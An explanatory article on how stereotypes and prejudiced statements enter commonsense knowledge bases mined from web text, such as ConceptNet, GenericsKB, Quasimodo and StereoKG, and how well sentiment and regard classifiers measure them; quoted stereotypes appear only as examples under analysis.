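# Stereotypes and offensive statements in commonsense knowledge mined from web text, and what filtering does about them

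## What is commonsense knowledge mined from the web, and when is a statement in it a stereotype?

Commonsense knowledge is made up of facts that nearly everyone knows but people rarely state. Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011), in *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, give as examples that mountains are taller than buildings and that rivers flow downhill. People rely on such facts whenever they talk, but because they leave them unsaid, computer programs have trouble learning them. Researchers have therefore built commonsense knowledge bases, which are collections of general statements about everyday things, people and behaviour for software to use. Each statement is called an assertion.

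Search engines, question-answering programs and chatbots can draw on a knowledge base for background they lack. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a conversation between a user in China and a chatbot running on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The chatbot's replies were fluent, but they didn't reflect that people in China think well of dragons and have trouble finding an espresso. After the researchers gave it assertions about Far East Asian culture, its replies suited the setting. Such assertions are called cultural commonsense knowledge, which consists of general statements tied to a particular country, region, religion or occupation. These statements can easily express prejudice, because each one attributes something to a group of people.

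Assertions are stored either as triples or as ordinary sentences. A triple splits an assertion into subject, predicate and object. One example is (apple, AtLocation, apple tree), from Open Mind Common Sense, a volunteer project that MIT's Media Lab started in 1999. An example of the sentence format is "Tofu is a major ingredient in many East Asian cuisines." Triples are convenient to query, because a program can fetch everything that has "apple" as its subject. Nguyen and colleagues chose sentences, arguing that triples often lose the nuance of the original wording and that language models can now take in plain text. For example, a triple made of tofu, a relation and East Asian cuisine would leave out the word "many".

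### Five collections

Much of the research on prejudice in commonsense knowledge concerns five collections, which come from different kinds of sources. ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, so people deliberately contributed much of its content, but it also includes material from expert-made sources. GenericsKB consists of whole sentences crawled from public websites. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found prejudice in both ConceptNet and GenericsKB. Quasimodo draws on search-engine queries and question-and-answer forums.

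Nguyen and colleagues ran their system, Candle, over C4, a huge cleaned crawl of web pages, and obtained 1.1 million assertions about 386 places, religions and occupations. StereoKG, which Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) built from Reddit and Twitter posts, is much smaller. It has 4,722 entries on five nationalities and five religious groups, including atheists.

### Sentences that survive their exceptions

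Most assertions, once written out, are generic sentences. A generic sentence, such as "dogs bark", is about a kind or group, gives no quantity and allows exceptions. Nguyen and colleagues look for this form. "Germans like their currywurst" qualifies for Candle, but "I visited Germany to eat currywurst" does not, because it reports one person's trip.

No single percentage separates the generics people accept as true from those they reject. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) collects some well-known cases. "Ducks lay eggs" seems true and "Ducks are female" seems false, although there are more female ducks than egg-laying ones. People accept "Ravens are black" despite albino ravens, and they accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although fewer than one mosquito in a hundred carries it.

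This makes generics very hard to refute. Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, compares "All boys play with trucks" with "Boys play with trucks". A boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves the first sentence but not the second. Similarly, naming an honest lawyer does not refute "lawyers are dishonest".

People also take a generic to apply to more of a group than they require before accepting it as true. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman showed this in 2010 with invented animals. They told some participants that "Morseths have silver fur" and asked what share of morseths had it; the average answer was about 95 percent. They told other participants what percentage of morseths had silver fur and asked whether the generic was true. The average percentage at which these participants accepted it was about 70, and people could accept it even when a small minority of the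 animals had the property. The gap disappeared when the sentence said "most morseths". Cella and colleagues later extended the test to invented groups of people, in four preregistered studies with 665 participants, and found a gap of equivalent size.

This is a problem for a knowledge base because a writer can state a generic about a group on slight evidence, and a later reader will take it to cover nearly everyone in the group. However, the participants had no prior opinions of the invented groups, and the gap may well be larger or smaller for groups people already have views about.

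The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has suggested a further reason why unpleasant generics catch on: people accept a generic more readily when the property is striking or dangerous. The 2026 study *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* explains the reasoning: failing to avoid something harmful does more harm than avoiding something harmless. The 2010 experiments supported this for animals, but the evidence for people is weaker. Cella and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which participants accepted threatening and helpful generics about social groups alike. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) found that danger makes a generic more acceptable, but that earlier work may have overestimated the effect. This evidence is too weak to attribute the unpleasant statements in knowledge bases to a special readiness to accept generics about danger.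 The gap between what people require to accept a generic and what they infer from it also exists for neutral properties.

Generics may also change how people explain a group's traits. In experiments by the psychologist Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and others, hearing generics about a group made people more inclined to see its traits as inborn and fixed. Noyes and Keil (2020) qualify this in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*. They taught 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented social group. The children always thought the group's properties were not accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds explained them by upbringing, while the older children's explanations depended on whether the property was biological or cultural. These results support the more modest conclusion that a generic makes a trait seem like more than a coincidence.

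Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, distinguish descriptive generics about social groups from normative ones, which express how members ought to be. People endorse "boys don't cry" although most boys do cry, and a parent who says it to a crying boy is telling him not to cry. If the sentence were copied into a knowledge base, it would look like a description of boys.

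### Chopsticks and dishonest lawyers

"The Chinese use chopsticks" and "lawyers are dishonest" have the same form. Each makes a present-tense claim about a whole group without saying how many members it applies to, and exceptions do not refute it. A program that searches for general statements by their grammar will therefore accept both. Mehrabi and colleagues did find the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) in ConceptNet.

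Using chopsticks is an action one can observe, whereas dishonesty is a trait one has to infer. Beukeboom describes a scale that social psychologists use for this distinction, running from "A hits B" through "A hurts B" and "A hates B" to "A is aggressive". More abstract descriptions are more informative about lasting character but harder to verify, and people tend to use them for behaviour that fits a stereotype. Could a program filter out stereotypes by keeping statements about actions and dropping those about traits?

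Verb type would make a poor filter. An action verb can express a trait, as in Beukeboom's example of a person "who runs from responsibility", and the ConceptNet triple (church, UsedFor, brain washing) is offensive even though it concerns an activity. The harmless tofu sentence, on the other hand, uses the verb "is". Telling a custom from a prejudice requires knowing something about the group and what people say about it.

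### What counts as a stereotype

From here on, "stereotype" means a generalised association between a social group and a trait or behaviour, applied to members regardless of their individual circumstances. This definition follows *WarBias* (Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk, 2026), which presents a test of language models for stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within their own country. *WarBias* does not assess whether a claim is statistically true of the group. It includes seemingly favourable stereotypes, such as idealised expectations of veterans, because these can also constrain how others treat a person.

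Beukeboom distinguishes a stereotype, which is a belief about a group, from prejudice, which usually means a negative feeling towards it. On this account, generalising is often harmless and helps people make sense of a complicated social world, but it does damage when somebody judges an individual by it. For example, "The Chinese use chopsticks" is a fair remark about table manners, but a waiter who takes away a Chinese guest's fork because of it is wrongly applying it to an individual.

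People may object to an assertion for any of four reasons. It can be false, like "tofu is a major ingredient in German cooking", which hurts nobody. It can be unfairly general, like "British people are brilliant", which is true of some British people and which Mehrabi and colleagues give as an example of favouritism. It can be offensive, which depends on how people react to it. GenericsKB's sentence calling lawyers a "menace to society" is a plausible example. Or it can be true but unflattering, like StereoKG's entry to the effect that Americans don't have free healthcare, which is broadly correct as a description of the American system.

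An assertion can have several of these faults at once, but each fault needs different evidence. We can tell whether a statement is false by checking the facts, and whether it generalizes unfairly by looking at how much members of the group differ. We can learn whether it offends only by asking people, preferably including some from the group. A program that scores only how negative a sentence sounds is likely to flag the healthcare entry but miss both the compliment to the British and the mistake about tofu.

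Mehrabi and colleagues count both strongly favourable and strongly unfavourable statements as overgeneralisation. They reason that "lawyers are dishonest" implies that all lawyers are. That is too strong as a literal reading, since a generic statement allows exceptions, but it is close to what Cella and colleagues found readers come away believing.

The wider concern behind this work is representational harm, which occurs when a system depicts a group in a way that reinforces the group's subordinate position. Its forms include stereotyping a group, denigrating it, and leaving it out. A knowledge base with a great deal about the British and almost nothing about Persians could therefore do representational harm even if every statement in it were inoffensive.

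### Can anyone draw the line?

Deshpande and colleagues did not try to separate stereotypes from cultural attributes in StereoKG. They write that the boundary between the two is unclear and that human experts also struggle with it because cultural knowledge is subjective. They use the two terms interchangeably and leave the sorting to future work, so StereoKG has no label to separate true statements about a culture from untrue or stigmatising ones.

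In their own evaluation, three students, a German with no religion, an Indian Hindu and an Iranian Muslim, rated 100 triples. They agreed well on whether a triple made sense (0.82, where 1 is complete agreement), less well on whether it was a stereotype or a piece of cultural knowledge (0.59), and least on how far they believed it (0.39). The researchers attribute the 0.59 to the subjectivity of what counts as a stereotype. That is plausible, but the question put stereotypes and cultural knowledge in one category, so the raters never had to distinguish them. Three raters are also very few. The low agreement on belief may be more informative, since it is hard to separate fact from stereotype without some agreement on the facts.

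Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) go further in *Culture is Not Trivia*, arguing that mining online talk about cultures can yield only stereotypes. Their example is the American Midwest, where people call a fizzy drink "pop". A Midwesterner who asks for a pop reveals where she comes from, while somebody who writes that Midwesterners say "pop" passes on a belief about them. A text-mining program collects the second kind of sentence, so its output records what writers believe about a group and reflects the group itself only indirectly.

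A knowledge base will therefore lack customs that nobody remarks on, and it may include reputations that have outlasted the facts behind them. Pittsburghers have a reputation for being unpretentious and fond of sport, which goes back to the city's immigrant, working-class and industrial past, though many residents now work in health care or higher education. Zhou and colleagues do not dismiss such data as useless, since a belief about a group usually arose from something real.

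Their argument is strongest for forums where outsiders ask about a group, whereas a crawl of the whole web also includes what firefighters write about firefighting. They also use "stereotype" more broadly than most people who complain about stereotypes do. They borrow the term from the linguist William Labov, who used it for ways of speaking that people comment on, fairly or not. By that standard the chopsticks sentence is also a stereotype, so calling a statement a stereotype no longer helps decide whether to delete it.

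Deleting every stereotype would also remove useful knowledge. Deshpande and colleagues built StereoKG partly to help programs recognise hate speech, which is difficult without a record of the stereotypes it draws on. Herdağdelen and Baroni argued in 2011 that an AI system dealing with people should know that people expect women to like shopping and men to like football, whether or not the expectation is right. They worried that such beliefs could sit unmarked among supposedly objective facts. A survey could check the claim "Many people think lawyers are dishonest", but the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) has no place to record whose opinion it is.

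## How do prejudiced statements get from web pages into a knowledge base?

ConceptNet can hold a triple that links lawyers with dishonesty only if somebody has connected the two. Quasimodo can acquire such a triple without anybody having stated it, because it collects questions. A person who types "why are lawyers so dishonest" into a search box takes the dishonesty for granted and asks for the reason.

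Romero, Razniewski and colleagues (2019) collected questions for *Commonsense Properties from Query Logs and Question Answering Forums* because people rarely write that dogs bark, but they do ask why dogs bark. Search companies keep logs of such questions and don't share them with outsiders, so Romero and colleagues used autocomplete, the list of suggestions that a search engine offers while somebody is typing. The suggestions are mostly queries that many people have entered.

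### One question, step by step

In the researchers' own example, Quasimodo sends Google the prefix "why do cats" and collects the suggestions, such as "why do cats purr", "why do cats like boxes" and "why do cats hate water". A search engine returns only five to ten suggestions at a time, so the program adds a letter ("why do cats a", "why do cats b") and keeps lengthening the prefix until fewer than five suggestions come back. It does the same with other openings, such as "why is", "how do" and "why can't", and with a list of about 120,000 subjects.

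About 13 million questions came from Google's suggestions and 200,000 from Bing. Four forums supplied more, including 3.5 million from Reddit and 2.5 million from Answers.com. About three quarters of the triples that the program then extracted came from Google's suggestions.

A set of rules then rewrites each question as a statement by deleting the question word, putting the subject before the verb and dropping "do", so that "why do cats hate water" becomes "cats hate water". Open information extraction tools, which don't need a fixed list of predicates, turn the statement into the triple (cats, hate, water). At this stage Quasimodo had 7.5 million candidate triples.

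Cleaning reduced the triples to about 2.3 million. The program changes "cats" to "cat" and puts verbs into their basic form. It moves words like "sometimes" and "always" into a separate field, moves negations into another, and deletes "so", "also" and "very much". It throws out triples that contain personal pronouns such as "we", have a subject that isn't on its list, or have one of a few odd objects such as "xbox". A finished entry looks like this: (lion, hunts, zebra, often, positive, Google, 0.4). The entry gives the triple, then the hedge, a mark showing that the statement isn't negated, the source and a score.

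The score is meant to measure how plausible the triple is. To calculate it, Quasimodo counts how often the predicate and object occur within five words of each other in the subject's Wikipedia article. It also checks Google's search result snippets, the text of Google Books, and the tags and captions people have given to images. A small classifier trained on 700 hand-labelled triples combines these counts. Its precision was 61 percent, so roughly four in ten of the triples it accepted were wrong.

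Romero and colleagues wanted wide coverage, so they used the scores only to rank triples and set no threshold for excluding them. The average score was 0.19. The comparison with Wikipedia and the other sources therefore did not contribute to the drop from 7.5 million to 2.3 million.

A threshold would probably have kept out some obscure prejudices, but I doubt it would have done much against familiar ones.

 

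The score depends on how often certain words appear together, and an article that calls a claim a myth contains the same words as one that endorses it. The researchers were also trying to remove triples that make no sense ("programmers eat python"), are untypical ("programmers drink espresso"), or would occur to few people at once ("programmers visit restaurants"), rather than offensive ones. A well-known prejudice easily passes the last of these tests because it comes to mind so readily. The researchers later asked 275 crowd workers to rate samples of the collection on the same three qualities, but not on offensiveness.

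Romero and colleagues knew that popular queries are often sensational, and hoped that later steps would deal with this. Two of them, Razniewski and Weikum, later wrote with Nguyen in *Advanced Semantics for Commonsense Knowledge Extraction* (2021) that Quasimodo's sources had brought in "heavily biased and sensational contents". Their example was the prefix "snakes eat", for which the suggestions included "themselves" and "children". For their own system, Ascent, they went back to ordinary web pages. Quasimodo kept growing. Version 4.3, from February 2021, had 6.3 million triples, about 89,000 of which mentioned a country or its inhabitants.

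### What a "why" question takes for granted

A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry credits this definition to Belnap and Steel. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a set of university lecture notes, uses the example "Why did Rex start the fire?" Every direct answer has a form like "Rex started the fire because...", which takes it for granted that he did. Someone who thinks Rex is innocent has to reject the question instead of answering it. If nobody rejects it, the conversation continues as though everyone agreed that Rex started the fire.

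"Why are X so Y?" works in the same way. It has a direct answer only if X are Y, and Quasimodo's rewriting rules discard the question and keep "X are Y". For questions about barking dogs, this is what the researchers wanted. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), had recommended presuppositions as a source of common sense, since a remark like "Both my legs hurt" reveals that people normally have two legs. But a presupposition shows only what the speaker regards as settled. People regard their prejudices as settled too, and the grammar of a question doesn't show whether it presupposes a prejudice or a fact.

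Questions often presuppose false things. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) examined some 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in about a quarter of them. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't. Another asked how insects survive the winter with such short lives, though not all insects are short-lived. The researchers had already removed toxic and subjective questions, so the figure measures factual mistakes, not prejudice. The share could be higher or lower among questions about the character of a nation or religion.

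When a forum question assumes something false, a reply often corrects it. Yu and colleagues relied on this, identifying false presuppositions by reading the reply with the most upvotes. Quasimodo, however, searched forums by post title, and titles don't include the replies, so a question that every reply corrects produces the same triple as one that nobody disputes. Autocomplete suggestions have no replies that could correct them.

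People are not especially good at catching presuppositions either. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, cite research showing that presuppositions often persuaded people more than direct assertions did, and that people processed them faster and less thoroughly. They tested three language models with 1,104 German questions about things that had never happened, such as a politician giving a language course at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84 percent of its responses, Llama-3-8B in about 16 percent and Mistral-7B in about 2 percent. Newer models may well do better, but Quasimodo's rewriting rules have no step for rejecting anything.

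### StereoKG's templates

StereoKG applies the same idea directly to social groups. Deshpande and colleagues searched Reddit and Twitter instead of relying on autocomplete, because Google filters its suggestions on sensitive subjects. Anyone who collects these suggestions therefore gets material that Google has already filtered to an unknown extent.

The search templates for StereoKG had a slot, SUB, for the name of a group. Most were openings of questions, such as "Why are SUB", "Why don't SUB" and "What makes SUB". Two were openings of statements ("SUB are so" and "SUB is such a"). The search found 11,259 questions and statements. The researchers used Quasimodo's published code to rewrite the questions as statements. They then grouped similar sentences, extracted triples, and discarded triples that contained personal pronouns or had lost the name of the group. This left 4,722 entries in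 StereoKG. Americans had the most, with 1,071, and Jews the fewest, with 43.

Deshpande and colleagues turned the triples back into sentences and ran a sentiment classifier over them to see how favourable the entries were. The classifier tended to rate sentences as negative merely because they contained a word like "atheists", so the researchers first replaced the names of the groups with general words such as "religion" and "nation".

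After this correction, 51.0 percent of the entries on atheists were negative, the highest share of any religious group. The lowest was 37.2 percent, for Jews. Among the nationalities, the French had the highest share of negative entries, 49.3 percent, with words like "elitist" and "vulgar" strongly associated with them, and the Germans had the lowest, 21.0 percent. Positive entries were rare for every group, and the highest share was 9.5 percent, for the Germans. Many entries were neutral, including 63.9 percent of those on the Chinese, which were often about food.

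Some of these percentages are based on very few entries; the 4.7 percent of entries on Jews that were positive is just two entries. Negative sentences also aren't always prejudiced, as the entry about American healthcare shows. The templates favour strong opinions too, since people who begin a sentence with "the French are so" seldom finish it with something neutral. The results are therefore good evidence of what such templates bring into a knowledge base, but they don't reliably show how Reddit and Twitter users talk about the French in general.

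### Two distortions that researchers have measured

Collecting statements instead of questions avoids the trouble with presuppositions, but web text still isn't a fair record of the world. People tend to write down what is striking and leave out what is usual, which is known as reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. People "were late" in this text about fifteen times as often as they "were on time". Plane crashes appeared more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

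This could produce prejudiced statements. Passengers post about the taxi driver who cheated them and not about the twenty who charged the right fare, so a program that counts posts will learn that taxi drivers cheat. But Gordon and Van Durme did not count statements about nationalities, religions or occupations, so extending their findings on murders and plane crashes to social groups is an inference. The closest case they mention concerns Cyc, a knowledge base that experts wrote by hand. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it contained from that time were famous.

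Counting how often a statement turns up doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier evaluation of 480 statements from Knext, a program that extracts general knowledge from text, people found statements more acceptable if they had turned up at least twice rather than once, but further repetition made almost no difference. Any score that consists largely of counts, like Quasimodo's, has this weakness.

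Collecting more text does not supply what people leave unsaid, judging by recent work on image captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion from the web, really describe where things are in relation to each other. Models trained on such captions were bad at judging positions, and more data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this. Explicitly asking annotators for the missing information did help. Captions are very different from claims about lawyers, but the same explanation applies, because the gap comes from people's writing habits, which stay the same however many pages a program reads.

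The other measured distortion is the loss of attribution, where a program keeps a claim but omits who made it. *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction* (Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "Early astronomers believed that the earth is the center of the universe." Two earlier extraction programs reduced this sentence to the claim that the earth is the centre of the universe. The researchers' own program, OLLIE, adds a field that attributes the claim to early astronomers.

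OLLIE was tested on 300 sentences from news, Wikipedia and a biology textbook. About 6 percent of the sentences produced an extraction that was someone's belief or statement, and recording whose it was corrected an error in 55 percent of those extractions. Another 10 percent produced an extraction that depended on a further clause, often a condition, as in "If he wins five key states, Romney will be elected President." Keeping the clause corrected 21 percent of these.

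Six percent is a small share, but it may well be higher in forums, where people often quote and contradict each other. OLLIE also relies on verbs like "believe" and "say" to recognise an attribution, so a sarcastic remark about a nationality, which has no such verb, would look sincere. A program can also extract a claim from a sentence that denies it. Knext learned 126 times that the sun may revolve around the earth, and Gordon and Van Durme suggest that this could come from such a denial, or from an inaccurate or fantastical text.

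Quasimodo's entries have a source field, which records where the program found the words ("Google" or "Reddit") but not who believes them.

### Three causes that remain inferences

Converting a sentence into a triple can remove its hedges. Quasimodo keeps "sometimes" in a separate field, but a user who loads only the subject, predicate and object gets an unqualified generic statement. Judging by the experiments with invented animals, readers will take that statement to cover nearly the whole group. Ignoring the field for negation is worse, because it reverses the meaning. StereoKG's cleaning deletes words such as "really" from its triples outright, but deleting "really" or "so" makes a claim milder, so cleaning doesn't always make matters worse. Neither paper reports how many statements about social groups became stronger or milder in this way.

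Many statements about a group may also come from people outside it. For Muslims, the forums Deshpande and colleagues searched included r/islam and r/Hijabis, but also r/atheism and r/exmuslim. For Americans, the only group-specific forum was r/AskAnAmerican, where people put questions to Americans. The method is also more likely to miss statements by group members. A German who writes about Germans will often say "we", which doesn't fit a template that needs the word "Germans", and both StereoKG and Quasimodo discard triples with personal pronouns. Outsiders' views are therefore probably over-represented, which fits the argument about online talk in *Culture is Not Trivia*. The extent is unknown because the researchers did not record who wrote each post.

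Collecting statements only from members of a group would not remove stereotypes about it. Herdağdelen and Baroni guessed the gender of Twitter users from their first names and compared how often men and women mentioned everyday actions. They also checked which pronouns and names appeared with each action in a general web corpus. Separately, they asked people to rate 441 actions as typically masculine or feminine. "Become nurse" got the most feminine rating possible and "catch football" the most masculine. The predictions from text had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So text written partly by men and women about their own lives still reproduces some of what people expect of each gender. The correlation can't show whether those expectations are accurate, or whether people write more about the things expected of them.

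The most obvious possible source of prejudiced statements in ConceptNet is the contributors' own prejudice. More than 16,000 volunteers supplied over 700,000 English facts by typing statements into the Open Mind Common Sense website. Romero and colleagues found a ConceptNet entry for "doctor" that places doctors on a golf course. Whoever entered it may have believed it, may have been reporting what people generally say about doctors, or may have been joking. The prejudice that Mehrabi and colleagues found in the finished collection is consistent with all three explanations.

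ConceptNet ranks its assertions by how many contributions support them, which should push one person's odd opinion down the list. But most assertions have too few contributions for this to work, as Nguyen and colleagues pointed out when they introduced Ascent. For example, ConceptNet lists trees, gardens and the Bible as places to find a snake, all with similar scores.

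## How many of the statements are prejudiced, and how is that measured?

In 2021 Mehrabi and colleagues became the first to measure how common prejudiced statements, such as the ConceptNet triple about dishonest lawyers, are in ConceptNet and GenericsKB. Because they had about 130,000 statements to judge, they used two programs that rate how favourable or unfavourable a sentence is, and asked people to label a sample for comparison. These ratings are related to prejudice but aren't a direct measure of it, so the value of the results depends on how closely the two match.

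### Scoring a statement

The researchers started with 329 words related to social groups, sorted into origin, gender, religion and profession. They took 321 of them from StereoSet, a test of language models for stereotypes, and added eight that it lacked, such as "Armenian". Besides words for people, such as nationalities, "man", "woman" and "Muslim", the list includes countries, the pronouns "he" and "her", and religious terms such as "Bible" and "church". The professions include "drawer", which in most statements presumably refers to furniture.

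They took every ConceptNet triple that contained one of these words, more than 100,000 in total, and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences that had one of the words as their topic. The GenericsKB sentences had already been filtered. According to *GenericsKB* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, its makers kept about 3.4 million of about 1.7 billion sentences.

Both programs need sentences, so Mehrabi and colleagues replaced each ConceptNet relation with a fixed phrase. The triple (American, IsA, citizen_of_America) became "American is a citizen of America". They then masked the group's name, much as Deshpande and colleagues later did for StereoKG. Results in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* support masking. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a toxicity scorer over StereoSet and got an average of 0.242 for sentences about religion and 0.148 for sentences about professions.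 They attribute the gap to the scorer, which penalised mentions of religion even in neutral sentences.

The first of the two programs, VADER, measures sentiment with a set of rules about the emotional tone of words. Its scores run from −1 to 1, and Mehrabi and colleagues counted scores of 0.05 or higher as positive and −0.05 or lower as negative. A single mildly emotional word can be enough for a statement to be counted as positive or negative.

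The second program measures regard, which is whether a sentence presents a group favourably, neutrally or unfavourably. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard because sentiment tools missed some obvious slights, such as "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", which two popular tools rated as neutral. Sentiment can also be negative when regard is positive, as in "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone".

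To build their classifier, Sheng and colleagues had language models complete openings such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for". Three people rated each of 360 completions, and 302 got a clear enough label to use. The classifier was trained on 212 of these and was right about 78 percent of the time on a test set of 30. With so few test sentences, its true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. It was also trained only on sentences about people's jobs and reputations, which are quite unlike "American is a citizen of America".

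### Two formulas and an example

Mehrabi and colleagues measure overgeneralisation separately for each group, as a percentage:

O⁻ = 100 × (negative statements about the group ÷ all statements about the group)

O⁺ is the same calculation with positive statements. Disparity is the variance of these percentages across groups, which is the average squared difference between each group's percentage and the mean. The researchers also calculate the variance of the number of statements per group.

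Suppose a small knowledge base covers three professions:

| Group | Statements | Negative | Positive | O⁻ | O⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 40 | 10 | 2 | 25 | 5 |
| Teachers | 20 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Plumbers | 60 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 5 |

The average O⁻ is 15. Lawyers are 10 above it, teachers are 10 below it and plumbers are at it, so the variance is (100 + 100 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 67. The square root of the variance, about 8 percentage points, is easier to interpret because it is a typical distance from the average. The statement counts average 40 and have a variance of about 267, so their typical distance from the average is about 16 statements.

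A knowledge base with low disparity can still be harmful. If a quarter of the statements about every profession were negative, the disparity in O⁻ would be zero. The percentages are also unreliable for groups with few statements, since a group with only two statements, both negative, has an O⁻ of 100.

### A tenfold difference between the collections

The table gives the main results. For the spread between groups, it shows the square roots of the variances that Mehrabi and colleagues published.

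| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Positive or negative regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Spread in negative sentiment | 2 points | 9 points |
| Spread in negative regard | 3 points | 15 points |
| Spread in positive sentiment | 5 points | 13 points |
| Spread in positive regard | 2 points | 11 points |
| Spread in number of statements | 376 | 488 |

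Some words had shares of positive or negative statements far from the average. The share of statements showing negative regard was as high as 17 percent for one word in ConceptNet and 100 percent for one in GenericsKB. The share with positive sentiment reached 30 percent in ConceptNet and 80 percent in GenericsKB. "Muslim" had a high share of negative statements and "teacher" a high share of positive ones. Statements about "CEO" leaned towards favourable regard and those about "politician" towards unfavourable, while "psychologist" had many of both kinds.

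Coverage was just as uneven. GenericsKB averaged about 90 sentences per word, but the most frequent words had as many as 6,000. Many others must have had very few, so the extreme percentages may come from a handful of sentences.

Sentence length probably explains part of the tenfold difference in measured prejudice between web pages and ConceptNet, much of which was written by volunteers. A ConceptNet triple typically becomes a sentence of about three words, according to *GenericsKB*. Sentences in *MGen* (2025), a newer collection of generic sentences from ordinary documents, average about 17 words. A longer sentence has more chances to contain a word that VADER counts as emotional. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't compare sentences of equal length, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference is due to content.

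### How often the programs agree with people

For the comparison with human judgement, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled about 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB. Three workers judged whether each statement showed favouritism, prejudice or neither.

The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.50 for GenericsKB and 0.38 for ConceptNet. Some of the programs' apparent mistakes will therefore be statements the workers disagreed about.

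On ConceptNet, the sentiment labels matched the human ones in 83.1 percent of cases and the regard labels in 75.4 percent. On GenericsKB the figures were 70.3 and 60.9 percent. Mehrabi and colleagues consider this reasonable agreement, but a program can score well on such a test simply by calling most statements neutral. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of the prejudiced statements that a program finds, and precision is the share of the statements it flags that really are prejudiced. The researchers calculated both for the two programs and for a simple list of loaded words:

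| | Prejudice: recall | Prejudice: precision | Favouritism: recall | Favouritism: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericsKB, keywords | 27.6% | 53.9% | 26.8% | 64.3% |
| GenericsKB, sentiment | 43.2% | 54.1% | 44.1% | 62.2% |
| GenericsKB, regard | 80.9% | 33.3% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| ConceptNet, keywords | 10.5% | 47.0% | 20.1% | 55.6% |
| ConceptNet, sentiment | 26.4% | 53.1% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
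| ConceptNet, regard | 69.8% | 34.2% | 43.6% | 38.3% |

For every 100 prejudiced sentences in the GenericsKB sample, the keyword list found 28 and wrongly flagged about 24 others. The sentiment program found 43 and wrongly flagged about 37. The regard program found 81, but also flagged about 162 sentences that people did not consider prejudiced. Deleting everything it marked as unfavourable would therefore remove about two acceptable sentences for each prejudiced one. Mehrabi and colleagues went on to filter ConceptNet with these programs.

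The 38.6 percent for GenericsKB is therefore not a rate of prejudice, because it includes compliments and most of the unfavourable labels are wrong by the workers' standard. Even if every flagged sentence had been unfavourable, correcting for the precision and recall in the table would lower the figure to about 16 percent.

That correction is only rough, because the labelled sample wasn't typical of the collections. A random sample of ConceptNet would have been almost entirely neutral, so the researchers made sure that theirs included a good number of each kind of statement. This probably makes recall look better than it is. Regard flagged only about 3,600 ConceptNet triples, of which perhaps 1,200 were prejudiced at the precision in the table. It left about 100,000 as neutral, and if just one in a hundred of those was prejudiced, it missed 1,000. Its recall across ConceptNet would then be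 about 55 percent at best, compared with 69.8 percent in the sample.

### Polarity without prejudice, and prejudice without polarity

Better training would remove only some of these errors, because both programs measure polarity (how favourable or unfavourable a sentence is) rather than prejudice (an unfair judgement of a group).

Mehrabi and colleagues present "British" as a case of extreme overgeneralisation, but the ConceptNet phrases with negative sentiment for that word include "accident and emergency" (a hospital department), "actual bodily harm" (a criminal offence) and "blind man's buff" (a children's game). These look like entries that a dictionary marks as British usage, and they express no opinion of the British. The negative phrases for "female" include both a disease, "cervical cancer", and a real prejudice, "weaker sex".

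One way to allow for unpleasant facts is to compare a text with a reference. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of language models that still uses the 2019 regard classifier, subtracts the negative regard in a Wikipedia text from that in the model's text, because Wikipedia can sound negative when it describes unhappy history. The same method could be used to compare a knowledge base's statements about a group with an encyclopedia article on that group. The result would still depend on the classifier and on how fair the article was.

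The opposite error, missing a prejudice expressed in neutral or friendly words, is harder to correct. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) lists "Bengalis eat rice and fish every day" as a stereotype, although it contains no unfavourable word. Makovska and colleagues include the claim that veterans "must always remain unbreakable", which sounds like admiration. Counting favourable statements as overgeneralisation, as Mehrabi and colleagues do, catches some of these cases. However, *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) warns that even an unbiased sentiment model could miss patronising praise and flattering stories that dehumanise the people in them.

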